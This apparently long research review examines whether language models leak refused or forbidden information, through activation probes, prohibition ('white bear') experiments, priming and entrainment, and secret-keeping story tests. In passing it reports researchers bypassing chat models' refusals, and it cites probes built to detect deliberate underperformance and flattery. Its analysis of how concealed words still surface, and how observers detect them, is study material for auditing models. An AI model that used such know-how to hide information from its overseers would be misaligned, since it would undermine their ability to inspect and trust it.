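A control task, which retrains the probe on shuffled labels, could not rule out that the probe rebuilt the answer from pay or danger, because shuffling also breaks the labels' link to pay and danger. It would show how much of the reported score comes from picking the best layer. The probe cannot predict shuffled labels for countries outside its training set, so its correlation in any one layer should be about zero, but the best of several dozen layers will still be somewhat above zero by chance.

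A text-only baseline would be more informative. Researchers would fit the same kind of regression to information from outside the model, such as public statistics about each occupation. They could also use a sentence encoder, a separate network that turns a piece of text into a vector. Let $r_h$ be the correlation between the probe's predictions and the refused answers, $r_t$ the correlation between the baseline's predictions and the answers, and $r_{ht}$ the correlation between the two sets of predictions. The partial correlation,

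$$\frac{r_h - r_t\,r_{ht}}{\sqrt{(1-r_t^2)(1-r_{ht}^2)}},$$

measures how closely the probe still tracks the answers once the baseline is taken into account. If $r_h = 0.7$, $r_t = 0.6$ and $r_{ht} = 0.8$, this is 0.46, and the activations add a good deal. If the baseline also reaches 0.7 and the two sets of predictions correlate at 0.9, it falls to 0.22.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, use a related method for a different purpose. They set aside whatever a sentence encoder can recover from the text and identify directions in the remainder. If a probe could predict refused answers from this remainder alone, its success would be much harder to explain by what the name suggests.

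Shrivastava and Holtzman report neither a shuffled-label control nor a text-only baseline, so it is hard to say how much this problem affects their results. In other settings the effect can be large. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes meant to detect deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias, and reports that filtering out the text that revealed the behaviour lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 50 out of 100.

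Whether a reconstructed answer counts as a leak depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who probes the vector learns what the model would have said, however the probe derives the answer. But if they could have predicted that answer equally well from the name and some public statistics, they gained nothing from access to the activations.

### Do the models use what the probes find?

Shrivastava and Holtzman argue that the models actively use the refused information. To test this, they asked the chat models to compare entities in pairs, for example by saying which of two occupations has the higher average IQ. The models usually refuse these questions too, so the researchers again bypassed the refusals. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each type of entity, which works out at about 32 comparisons per occupation. From the results they estimated a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, which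 gives each entity $i$ a score $s_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ is chosen over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}.$$

For gemma-2-9b-it, the probe's predictions and the Bradley-Terry scores had a rank correlation above 0.7 for two attributes of occupations, IQ and the percentage of women. Correlations were higher on average for countries. As before, these figures come from the best layer. The transferred probes and the pairwise rankings also tended to do well on the attributes that probes predicted well. The researchers left out fictional names because the models still would not make the comparisons.

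The models produce similar rankings whether someone asks for a number or a comparison. This is good evidence that they answer consistently, since random answers would be unlikely to agree. It is weaker evidence that they use the information elsewhere, because the comparison question is explicitly about the refused attribute. A model could give the same ranking of occupations by IQ without ever using an occupation's supposed IQ when giving careers advice.

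The example of a chatbot that steers someone towards an easier degree because of their job is still hypothetical, and Shrivastava and Holtzman list richer tasks as future work. A better test would change the vector at the occupation's name along the probe's direction, keep the conversation the same, and check whether the advice changed. If it did, the refused attribute would be influencing a conversation in which nobody had asked about it.

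### Forbidding a model to mention something

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied prompts that forbid a model to mention something, using 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. The title refers to a 1987 psychology experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, in which trying not to think about a white bear could make the thought more prominent. The researchers wrote 136 short writing tasks and gave each one to Llama-3.1-8B in five versions. For the white bear, one task was "Describe an arctic environment", followed by one of these:

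| Version | Added text |
|---|---|
| Absent | none |
| Mentioned | "Include white bear in the description." |
| Direct prohibition | "Do not mention white bear." |
| Indirect prohibition | a ban on alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" |
| Unrelated prohibition | "Do not mention flowers." |

They trained a probe for each concept on sentences that evoked it and similar sentences that did not. Each probe scores a vector from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the vector looks more like those from sentences that evoked the concept. When analysing the direct and indirect prohibitions, they left out any response that named the forbidden concept.

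They took the vectors from the last token, from an average over all tokens, and from the tokens associated with the concept. These are the scores at the layers where the direct prohibition differed most from the absent version:

| Vector | Layer | Absent | Mentioned | Direct prohibition | Indirect prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.366 | 0.667 | 0.604 |
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.160 | 0.761 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
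| Tokens associated with the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.873 | 0.883 | 0.556 |

The direct prohibition raised the score at the last token by 0.278. The effect peaked somewhere in layers 1 to 4 and then faded. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that the concept briefly becomes more accessible as the model parses the instruction, and that later layers weaken it as the model prepares to comply.

A simpler explanation may be that the probe, reading the end of the instruction in an early layer, is detecting nearby words. Of the five versions, only the direct prohibition, "Do not mention white bear", ends with the concept's name. The indirect prohibition, which has the second-highest score, ends with a description of the bear. "Include white bear in the description" names the concept just as plainly but ends with other words, and its score of 0.366 is slightly lower than when the prompt doesn't mention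 white bears at all. Ramnauth and Scassellati recognise that the end of an instruction can bias the reading, and give this as a reason for averaging over all the tokens.

But the average includes the vectors at the name itself. At the tokens associated with the concept, the direct prohibition scored 0.583 higher than the absent version at layer 0, before any layer of the network had run, so this gap can only reflect the words in the prompt. The same problem appears when Ramnauth and Scassellati repeat the test on Mistral-7B with the indirect prohibition, averaging over all tokens. The largest gap, 0.526, is again at layer 0.

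### How far the controls help

The indirect prohibition shows that the probe isn't just recognising the concept's name. But describing a large white mammal in the Arctic could raise the polar bear score even without a prohibition. Separating the two effects would require a prompt with the same description and no prohibition, such as "Large white mammals live in arctic regions". If that prompt raised the score just as much, the prohibition would have no additional effect.

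The unrelated prohibition could show whether any ban has a similar effect, but Ramnauth and Scassellati use it mainly in their analyses of attention and of the text. They found no clear difference in overall attention to the concept's tokens between the direct and unrelated prohibitions, though they had only seven matched cases. Some individual heads in the middle layers attended more to the concept when the prompt forbade it, both in this comparison and in a larger one with the mentioned version. This extra attention might help the model avoid the concept, but nobody has yet tested that by switching those heads off.

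Over most of the network, scores are highest when the concept is mentioned, lower when it is suppressed, and lowest when it is absent. Averaged across layers, Llama scored 0.772 when the prompt asked it to include the concept, 0.553 under the indirect prohibition, and 0.138 when the prompt left the concept out. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT showed the same order. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore conclude that they did not find the strong form of the white bear effect, in which prohibiting a concept would make it more recoverable than asking for it. The direct prohibition scores highest in the table above, which shows only the layers where it stood out most from the absent version.

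These scores also help show whether an instruction before a name changes what the model loads at the name, which the recall experiments left open. In "Do not mention white bear" and "Include white bear", the vectors at the name can differ only because of the words before it. The scores at the concept's tokens were the same at layer 0. At layer 12, where the gap was widest among the layers reported, they were 0.830 for the prohibition and 0.903 for the request, against 0.140 for the absent version, so the prohibition removed about a tenth of the signal. The comparison is rough because the request's score may include tokens from responses that named the concept, and because the probe detects the concept itself instead of facts about it. Still, the scores show little sign that a prohibition stops the model from representing the forbidden concept.

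### A small drift in the text

Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured how close each response was in meaning to the concept:

| Version | Average similarity to the concept | Responses that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| Unrelated prohibition | 0.299 | 12.3% |
| Direct prohibition | 0.284 | 0% |
| Indirect prohibition | 0.282 | 0% |
| Absent | 0.275 | 10.0% |

In matched pairs, the text written under a direct prohibition was 0.012 closer to the concept than the text from the absent version. This effect is small, with the average difference only 0.23 times the standard deviation of the differences (Cohen's $d$). The drift was stronger for some concepts, including knives, passwords and self-harm. When told not to mention self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning instead.

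An observer could learn very little from a drift this small. The standard errors imply that individual responses vary by about 0.12 around their average, ten times the drift. Suppose someone uses only the similarity of a single response to guess whether its prompt had forbidden the concept or never raised it. If similarity is roughly normally distributed, they would be right about 52% of the time. Some concepts would be easier to detect, and someone who saw many responses to the same prompt might do better.

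It is also unclear whether the drift comes from the forbidden concept. Text written under the unrelated prohibition (a ban on flowers) was closer to the concept (white bears) than text written under the direct prohibition, by 0.0115 in matched pairs. Adding any restriction may change how the model writes, which could account for some of the difference from the absent version.

The responses that Ramnauth and Scassellati left out make the comparison somewhat unfair to both sides. The averages for the absent version and the unrelated prohibition include responses that name the concept, which are probably closer to it in meaning. Without those responses, the gap between the direct prohibition and the absent version might be larger than 0.012, and the gap in the other direction might shrink. A better test would compare only the responses that avoid the concept, in every version.

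The same exclusions make the zeros in the table weaker evidence. The figures for the direct prohibition come from 375 responses, compared with 408 for the absent version. If all 33 missing responses named the concept, the model broke the rule about 8% of the time, only slightly less often than it named the concept without a prohibition. These results also concern the meaning of whole responses, whereas priming experiments test whether a prohibition makes the forbidden word itself more likely.

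### Telling a model not to think about something

To learn what a model does with a forbidden word after reading it, researchers can examine the model's internal vectors at only the tokens it writes. Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, did this with the company's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey asked the model to copy a sentence and either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. Lindsey then measured how closely the vectors at the copied sentence matched a direction for that word, obtained from earlier prompts about it.

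All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The difference usually emerged in the second half of the network and shrank towards the end. It was typically larger in older and less capable models. Most models also represented the word somewhat more strongly than baseline even when told not to think about it. The difference was much smaller or absent when prompts only mentioned the word in a positive or negative statement, such as "I don't often think about [word]."

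Newer models differed most from older ones in the final layers. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still represented above baseline in the final layer, but in Opus 4.1 its representation had fallen back to baseline. Lindsey describes the representation in the newer models as "silent" because it has practically no effect on what the model writes. Someone inspecting the activations could still find the word in the middle layers, even though the output is an ordinary copied sentence.

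The small excess after "don't think" is difficult to interpret because the prompt contains the word, and Lindsey had no version that left it out. *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b*, a replication on an open model, adds this baseline. In one of its tests, a tool translated the vector at each token into a written description, and GPT-4.1 scored the description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the word. *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b* reports the following averages:

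| Instruction | Average score per token |
|---|---|
| Think about the word | 54.4 |
| Don't think about the word | 1.2 |
| The prompt never mentions the word | 0.04 |

The signal left after "don't think" came mostly from spikes at single tokens. The result looks similar in other models. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* covers 14 open-weight models with 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The forbidden word was near baseline in these models but often slightly above it, and the gap between the two instructions had no clear trend with size. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, tested 25 open-weight models and found that most could reduce the word's signal to about its level with no instruction. Some kept a weak residue, strongest at punctuation and short words such as "the".

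This need not contradict Ramnauth and Scassellati, who could decode forbidden concepts in every part of the network, because their averages include the prompt, where the concept's name or description stays in the activations whatever the model does next. The other experiments read activations only from the model's own copy of the sentence. A model can keep the word out of these later vectors by attending less to it, without changing the vector at the word itself. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* favours a similar explanation, in which the instruction marks the word as more or less worth attending to.

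The tasks also differ in how relevant the forbidden concept is. Copying a sentence about a sunset does not involve aquariums, whereas polar bears are an obvious part of a description of the Arctic. Keeping a relevant concept out of the activations may be much harder. It may be harder still for a stored fact about someone the user is discussing, since the model could load it again each time their name comes up.

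In a few cases in the Gemma replication, avoiding the forbidden word affected the text. The model failed to copy the sentence in only 4 of 2,500 "don't think" runs, and each time the sentence contained the forbidden word. Given a sentence about fresh bread baking in the oven, it wrote "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment." A reader could tell that something was wrong without access to the activations, and could probably guess that the missing word was "bread".

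Even when a probe's reading appears to return to baseline, the activations may still carry information about the forbidden word in another form. In a comment on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a forum post about the study by Kowalski and colleagues, one reader points out that a model has to keep track of what it must avoid. It might represent "avoid bread" along a different direction from "bread", so a probe for bread would find little even though the activations still identified the forbidden word. The researchers replied that this was possible. One test would be to train a probe on the copied sentences alone to predict which of several words each prompt had forbidden. If the probe succeeded, an auditor might learn what a model had been told to avoid even when the ordinary direction for that word showed nothing.

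## Priming experiments: does exposure to a word or fact shape unrelated text?

Priming experiments expose a model to a word or fact, then check whether it appears in text on an unrelated subject. Probing studies, by contrast, start with the model's activations.

The idea of priming comes from psychology. In 1971 David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt found that people recognise a word faster when it comes with a related one, such as "butter" with "bread", an effect called semantic priming. In separate research on thought suppression, Wegner and colleagues found in 1987 that people who had first tried not to think of a white bear afterwards thought of it more than people who had been free to do so from the start. A 2020 meta-analysis by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis supports this rebound. While people are still suppressing a thought, it seems to come up more often mainly when something else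 is taxing their attention.

A language model can be exposed to a word in training, which changes its weights, or in the prompt, which doesn't. The two kinds of exposure have different effects and risk leaking different secrets.

### Priming by training

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested what a model picks up from a single new text. They generated 1,320 texts, each built around one of 12 keywords (three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods). Some were plain facts, some were fantastical stories and some were just scrambled words. The researchers mixed one text at a time into a model's ordinary training for 20 to 40 steps. They then gave the model openings on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and measured how much likelier the keyword had become:

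$$S_{\text{prime}} = \mathbb{E}_{T}\left[\frac{P_{\text{after}}(x \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(x \mid T)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is the keyword, $T$ runs over the openings, and a score of 1 means no change.

One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The effect was much weaker, but still present, on prompts about other themes, such as jobs or countries.

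The best predictor of priming, among eight measurements the researchers took before training, was the probability the model gave the keyword in the text that contained it. Texts primed the model when this probability was below about 0.001, with very little priming above that. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three presentations of a text were enough to produce it, even at one every 20 steps.

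In an earlier study, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) found something similar with numbers. They trained a model on the false claim that mammals came to Earth 79 million years ago. The model then used 79 for mammals' running speed and the distance they travelled. Mundane and scrambled texts with the same keywords primed it much less.

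It is unclear why surprising texts prime more. One natural explanation is that a model has to change more to learn them. Priming grew along with memorisation over the first few training steps in PaLM 2, which fits this explanation, but not in Llama or Gemma.

Sun and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce priming. The first rewrites the text so that related words lead up to the keyword and make it less surprising. For example, the rewritten text describes a ripe banana as "a bright red-orange color" before calling it vermilion. On the 48 texts that primed most, this reduced priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The second discards the largest 8% of the changes that training made to the weights, which reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%. With either method, the model still largely retained the text.

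### A confidential fact learned in fine-tuning

A company might fine-tune a model on its internal documents, one of which says that it will build its next factory in Tajikistan. If the model had assigned "Tajikistan" a very low probability in that sentence before fine-tuning, it may afterwards mention Tajikistan when customers ask about other countries. A customer who noticed would learn that the model was prone to mentioning Tajikistan, but not that the company planned a factory there. A competitor with access to the original model could learn more by asking both versions the same questions and looking for words that the fine-tuned version used more often.

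How easily a customer would notice the word depends on the probabilities behind the score. A word that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand has a priming score of 100, but a customer would still need to read about 10,000 answers to see it once. However, Sun and colleagues found that the keyword often displaced an answer the model had been confident about, which a customer could notice quickly.

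The threshold also depends on how surprising a fact is, which has little to do with how sensitive it is. If the clinic trained a model on Anna Reyes's record, the words "metformin for type 2" would make "diabetes" highly predictable. The diagnosis would probably cause little priming, even though it is what the clinic wants to protect.

Both remedies aim to keep the text in memory while stopping it from spreading into unrelated answers, so someone who asked the right question might still extract the fact. The researchers also did not tell any model to keep the texts secret. Their results show how a fact can spill into unrelated answers by default, and an instruction or further training might reduce that.

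### Irrelevant words in the prompt

When Sun and colleagues put the same texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the keyword's initial probability predicted priming much less accurately. But words in a prompt can influence unrelated text in other ways.

Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named one such priming effect "semantic leakage" in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". When the prompt described a man who likes koalas, it gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves. The researchers wrote 109 such prompts, each with a control that left out the irrelevant concept, and ran them on 13 GPT and Llama models. They counted how often the answer to the full prompt was closer in meaning to the concept than the answer to the control was. If the concept had no influence, this would happen half the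 time.

Leakage occurred between 61% and 86% of the time, depending on the model and the measure of similarity. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose judged the answers of Llama 3 70B Instruct and put its leakage rate at 66.7%, a little below the automatic scores. Instruction-tuned Llama models generally leaked more than their base versions, which the researchers suspect is because tuning rewards specific answers over generic ones. Leakage also appeared in longer texts. For example, GPT-4o's story about a child called Coral was full of seashells, crabs and dolphins.

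Some of the measured leakage is ordinary coherence. Smilga (2025) points out in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* that if a prompt says a house is green and the model then mentions "a green house", the measure counts that as leakage. Smilga tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the smallest usually leaked least. But it also tended to write the same continuation whatever colour the prompt mentioned, so its low score partly reflects how little the prompt influenced its output.

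The leakage rate can be read as how often an observer would correctly identify the answer to the full prompt. The observer knows the concept, sees both answers, and picks the one closer to the concept. At a leakage rate of 75%, an observer who saw only one answer would be right about 68% of the time, assuming similarity scores are normally distributed with equal spread. That is well above the 52% implied by the drift that Ramnauth and Scassellati measured under a direct prohibition. But a real observer often doesn't know which concept to look for, and nobody had asked these models to hide anything. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports that a secret word still shaped models' stories when they were told to conceal it.

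### When the concept belongs to someone else

A model that connects yellow with school buses might be making a poor inference about what kind of person likes yellow. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this with prompts that attached the concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They used 246 prompts in three versions on nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The concept still leaked into the completions of all nine models, and four leaked more when it belonged to someone else.

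The same effect appeared with gender stereotypes. When someone in the prompt walked past a cosmetics store or came near something else stereotypically female, models called that person female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a neutral prompt. Across male and female stereotypes, being near the thing had 73% of the effect of engaging with it.

An instruction about one person's record may therefore not be enough to protect privacy. If the clinic's prompt contained several patients' records, one patient's diabetes could influence what the assistant wrote about another's diet. A caller who noticed this might suspect that the wrong patient had diabetes.

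### Any word can become more likely

*Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler effect than semantic leakage, called contextual entrainment. Once a token has appeared in the prompt, the model gives it a higher probability later on, whether or not it is relevant. Unlike semantic leakage, this effect does not depend on meaning.

The experiments put a short piece of text in front of a factual question and compared the probabilities with and without it. The text could be a related fact, an unrelated fact, a falsehood or a single random word. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made that word a more likely answer. In Llama and GPT-2 models, the added words typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and adding them to the prompt raised it by a factor of 10 to 100. The word usually remains an unlikely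 answer even after this increase, so the effect would show up mainly in the probabilities and rarely in the generated text.

Falsehoods had a stronger effect than true statements, so meaning matters to some extent. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that it also determines what happens as models grow. They measured the change in a word's score before the softmax. A change of $s$ multiplies the word's odds against a competitor with an unchanged score by $e^{s}$. From the smallest Cerebras-GPT model (111 million parameters) to the largest (13 billion), the results were:

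| Text before the question | Change in score, smallest model | Change in score, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer to the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The larger model was much less affected by the falsehood but more affected by the random word, whose odds rose about sevenfold, compared with about twofold in the smaller model. The Pythia models showed the same pattern. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) tested whole sentences in 26 models and found that entrainment fell with size. This is consistent with the falsehood result, because the sentences were all meaningful statements. A password in a prompt is more like the random word. We don't know whether the random word's effect keeps growing with size in today's much larger, instruction-tuned models, since Cerebras-GPT and Pythia are older base models.

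A small share of attention heads seems to be responsible for the effect, 3% to 10% according to Niu and colleagues and 2% to 4% according to Liu and Chu. Switching these heads off greatly reduced the effect, and in Liu and Chu's study it didn't hurt performance. Niu and colleagues argued that different kinds of fact rely largely on different heads, but Liu and Chu found a set of heads shared across kinds of fact, and Zheng and Shi (2026) also found shared heads in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. In Llama 3.1 8B, one set of 80 heads worked about as well across 19 kinds of relation as sets tailored to each. A developer might therefore be able to reduce accidental copying from the prompt without knowing the secret in advance, though none of these studies tested this on a secret.

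Entrainment can expose only words that are already in the prompt. It could leak the clinic's written diagnosis, but not a diagnosis that the model inferred from a prescription.

### "Do not mention X"

An instruction not to mention something usually has to name it, and entrainment makes the model more likely to produce that name. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models show Wegner's rebound. They built 5,000 prompts, each with a topic, an instruction such as "Do not mention sheep", and up to 1,024 tokens of filler. They measured the probability of the forbidden word in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B.

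They expressed the result in bits, as the difference from the word's average log-probability after the longest 5% of fillers:

$$\Delta s(\ell) = \log_2 p(X \mid \ell) - \mu_{\text{base}},$$

where $\ell$ runs from 0 for the shortest filler to 1 for the longest. A rebound of one bit means that the word is twice as likely as in the baseline.

The models generally showed a rebound immediately after the instruction. It was strongest with filler on the same topic (cows and pigs, when the forbidden word was "sheep"), weaker with grammatical but nearly meaningless filler, and weakest with repetition. The detailed results show rebound fading as the filler gets longer, although the abstract describes it as growing. In the eight models other than GPT-OSS-20B, rebound fell to half its peak before $\ell$ reached a quarter.

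GPT-OSS-20B showed almost no rebound, and with repetition the forbidden word became less likely than in the baseline. Mann and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture or a larger share of synthetic training data might explain this. GPT-OSS-20B is also one of the more recent models tested. The others include base models such as GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M, which mostly process "Do not mention sheep" as text containing the word "sheep" rather than as an instruction.

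### The prohibition or the mention?

The baselines can't separate the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of naming it. Let $m(\ell)$ be how much the mention raises the word's log-probability, and $d(\ell)$ the additional effect of the prohibition, which is negative if the prohibition works. If the two simply add up and the filler has no effect of its own,

$$\Delta s(\ell) = [m(\ell) - m(1)] + [d(\ell) - d(1)].$$

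Suppose the mention adds 8 bits at first and 1 bit after the longest filler, while the prohibition subtracts 2 bits at first and none by the end. The measured rebound is $7 - 2 = 5$ bits, even though the prohibition never made the word more likely. Filler on the same topic is another problem, because a passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" more likely whatever the instruction was.

Mann and colleagues also compared each prompt with a neutral version, but the neutral version left out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. That comparison measures $m + d$, which would be $8 - 2 = 6$ bits in this example and would again look like rebound. Isolating $d$ would require a neutral prompt that mentions sheep without forbidding them.

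*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) has the same limitation, but its results are easier to interpret because the forbidden word's probability fell more often than it rose. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers and told it not to use the expected word, which appeared in the prompt only in that instruction. Adding the instruction lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 on about half of the questions and raised it on about 16%. If mentioning a word never makes it less likely, the prohibition must have worked wherever the probability fell, and must have more than offset any effect of the mention. Where the probability rose, the prohibition may have backfired, or it may have been too weak to offset the mention.

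The instruction still failed often. The model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word for 624 of the 2,500 questions. In sampled answers, the failure rate rose from 5% when the word was already unlikely without the instruction to 44% when it was the obvious answer. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the failures, but also in 13% of the successes. Rebound could therefore explain only a minority of the failures, and most seem to have happened because the instruction was too weak.

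In another design, every prompt contains the answer and only the instruction varies. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, gave a model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning that led from the question to the answer. In one condition they also told it not to reveal the answer until the end.

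With the instruction, the reasoning contained fewer of the answer's words. But the answer's influence on the writing grew by another measure, the average drop in the model's uncertainty about each next token when it could see the answer:

$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t}\big[H(\cdot \mid Q, R_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid Q, A, R_{<t})\big],$$

where $Q$ is the question, $A$ the answer, $R$ the reasoning and $H$ the entropy of the next-token distribution. Peng and colleagues explain this with Wegner's theory that avoiding a thought requires monitoring for it. A less psychological explanation is that careful hints around an answer are hard to predict unless one knows the answer. Either way, an instruction to conceal something can make the text depend on it more, even as the telltale words disappear. The setting is unusual, though, because the reasoning has to lead to the answer. An assistant booking an appointment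 has no such reason to write towards the patient's diagnosis.

### Early layers can hold a word and suppress it

Mann and colleagues report that early layers suppress the forbidden word, whereas Ramnauth and Scassellati found that a direct prohibition made the concept most recoverable there. Rana found that early layers made no difference. The three studies measured different things:

| Study | Measurement | Early layers | Later layers |
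|---|---|---|---|
| Ramnauth and Scassellati (Llama-3.1-8B) | How clearly a probe detects the concept | The prohibition's extra signal peaks in layers 1–4 | The extra signal fades |
| Mann and colleagues (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | How the word's probability changes when they switch off a head | Heads in layers 0–7 tend to lower it | Strong effects both ways in layers 8–16, small ones after 20 |
| Rana (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | How the word's probability changes when the vector at the answer comes from a run without the instruction | No effect in layers 0–17 | Growing effects from layer 18, in both directions |

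A probe tests whether a vector represents a word, while switching off a head tests how that head affects the output. Suppose an early vector represents the forbidden word with a strength of 3, and a head reads it and lowers the word's final score by 2. The probe will easily find the word, and switching off the head will raise the word's score by 2, which shows that the head suppresses it. Both results are correct, and the second depends on the first, because the head can't suppress a word that isn't represented anywhere. GPT-2 Small has a head like this, which lowers the score of words that it finds earlier in the text.

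Another reason Rana's result differs is that the experiment replaced the vector only at the position where the model was about to answer. In the early layers, that vector contained little information from the instruction, and later layers could still get that information from the instruction's own tokens. Early processing of the instruction could therefore matter a great deal without showing up in this test.

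### Does enrichment cause any of this?

Priming experiments can show that a model uses a word or fact and sometimes expresses it. They don't measure enrichment, and most of their results can be explained without it. The effect of random words in the entrainment studies doesn't depend on stored facts. The model that described sand as vermilion had learned the link in training, with no named entity whose facts it might load.

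Semantic leakage comes closest. The prompt about Henry and Michael contains koalas but not eucalyptus, so the model must have supplied eucalyptus from its weights. The early layers may have retrieved eucalyptus at "koalas", before the question about Michael's food, and a later head may then have copied it, as Chughtai and colleagues' subject heads do. But the model could also have produced the same output by retrieving eucalyptus only when it reached "food" and combined the two words.

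Geva and colleagues' patching method could tell these apart. Researchers could give the later layers only an early version of the vector at "koalas", from before most of the enrichment, and check whether the model still writes that Michael eats eucalyptus. If it no longer did, that would link the loading of facts at a name to a leak visible in the text.

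## Secret-keeping tests on what models write

Priming experiments show that a word in the prompt can change what a model writes, but few test whether a reader could recover the word from the text. In secret-keeping tests, researchers put a secret in the prompt, tell the model to conceal it while doing another task, and measure how often someone who sees only the output can identify the secret.

### A secret word and an unrelated story

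In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West gave a model a secret word in its system prompt (the developer's instructions) and asked for a short story on any subject. The 15 secret words were five objects such as "violin", five abstract nouns such as "patience" and five neutral words such as "invoice". The standard instruction was not to mention the word, refer to it or hint at it. A stricter version prohibited any associated themes, imagery or word choices.

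No story contained its secret word, but many contained details that pointed to it. When the secret was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a slender stringed instrument and a bow. When it was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

To measure this, the researchers showed two stories with different secret words to another instance of the model that wrote them, and asked it which story hid a particular word. Random guessing would be right half the time. In a harder test, the guesser saw one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the word.

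| Model | Right story, standard instruction | Right story, "actively hide" | Exact word named, standard instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
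| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

The standard instruction helped most models. When the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser picked the right story 97% to 100% of the time for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. For Opus, the guesser was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

The percentages are less precise than they look. Each model's score under one instruction comes from about 420 trials, but those trials reuse the same 15 stories. The stories make 105 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair with both words and in both orders. One unusual story therefore affects 56 trials, and a statistical test that treats all 420 as independent overstates the certainty. GPT-5.4's guesser was right every time for "entropy" and never for "bracket". If accuracy varied between words with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the average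 would be about 9 points. A score of 79% would still be well above chance, but 42% could easily be noise. GPT-5.4 also scored 41% and 33% on two further sets of 15 words, which gives some support for a real effect.

### Why a score below chance is still a leak

Under the stricter instruction, most models wrote stories that were conspicuously unlike their secret. To hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over ninety. A guesser looking for the more patient of two stories will usually pick the wrong one, so anyone who knows this can usually find the right one by picking the less patient story.

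Suppose that each story is equally likely to be the one hiding the word, and that the guesser errs equally often whichever it is. This is what information theory calls a binary symmetric channel. If the guesser is right with probability $p$, the guess carries

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which story hides the word. One bit would settle the question. Reversing every guess swaps $p$ and $1-p$, which leaves $I$ unchanged, so only the distance from 50% matters:

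| Accuracy | Accuracy after reversing guesses below 50% | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 79% | 0.26 bits |
| 42% | 58% | 0.02 bits |
| 8.8% | 91.2% | 0.57 bits |

By this measure, GPT-5.4 revealed about 30 times as much under the stricter instruction as under the standard one. Its result under the stricter instruction was also more than twice Llama 4's under the standard one.

These figures apply only if the reader knows whether to reverse the guess. For Opus, the guesser was right 78.1% of the time under one instruction and 25.0% under the other. A reader who thought the two instructions equally likely would expect to be right 51.6% of the time, or 48.4% if they reversed every guess, and would learn almost nothing. Telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences only partly made up for not knowing the instruction. The guesser's accuracy rose to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok,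 but stayed below 50% for the other four models tested this way.

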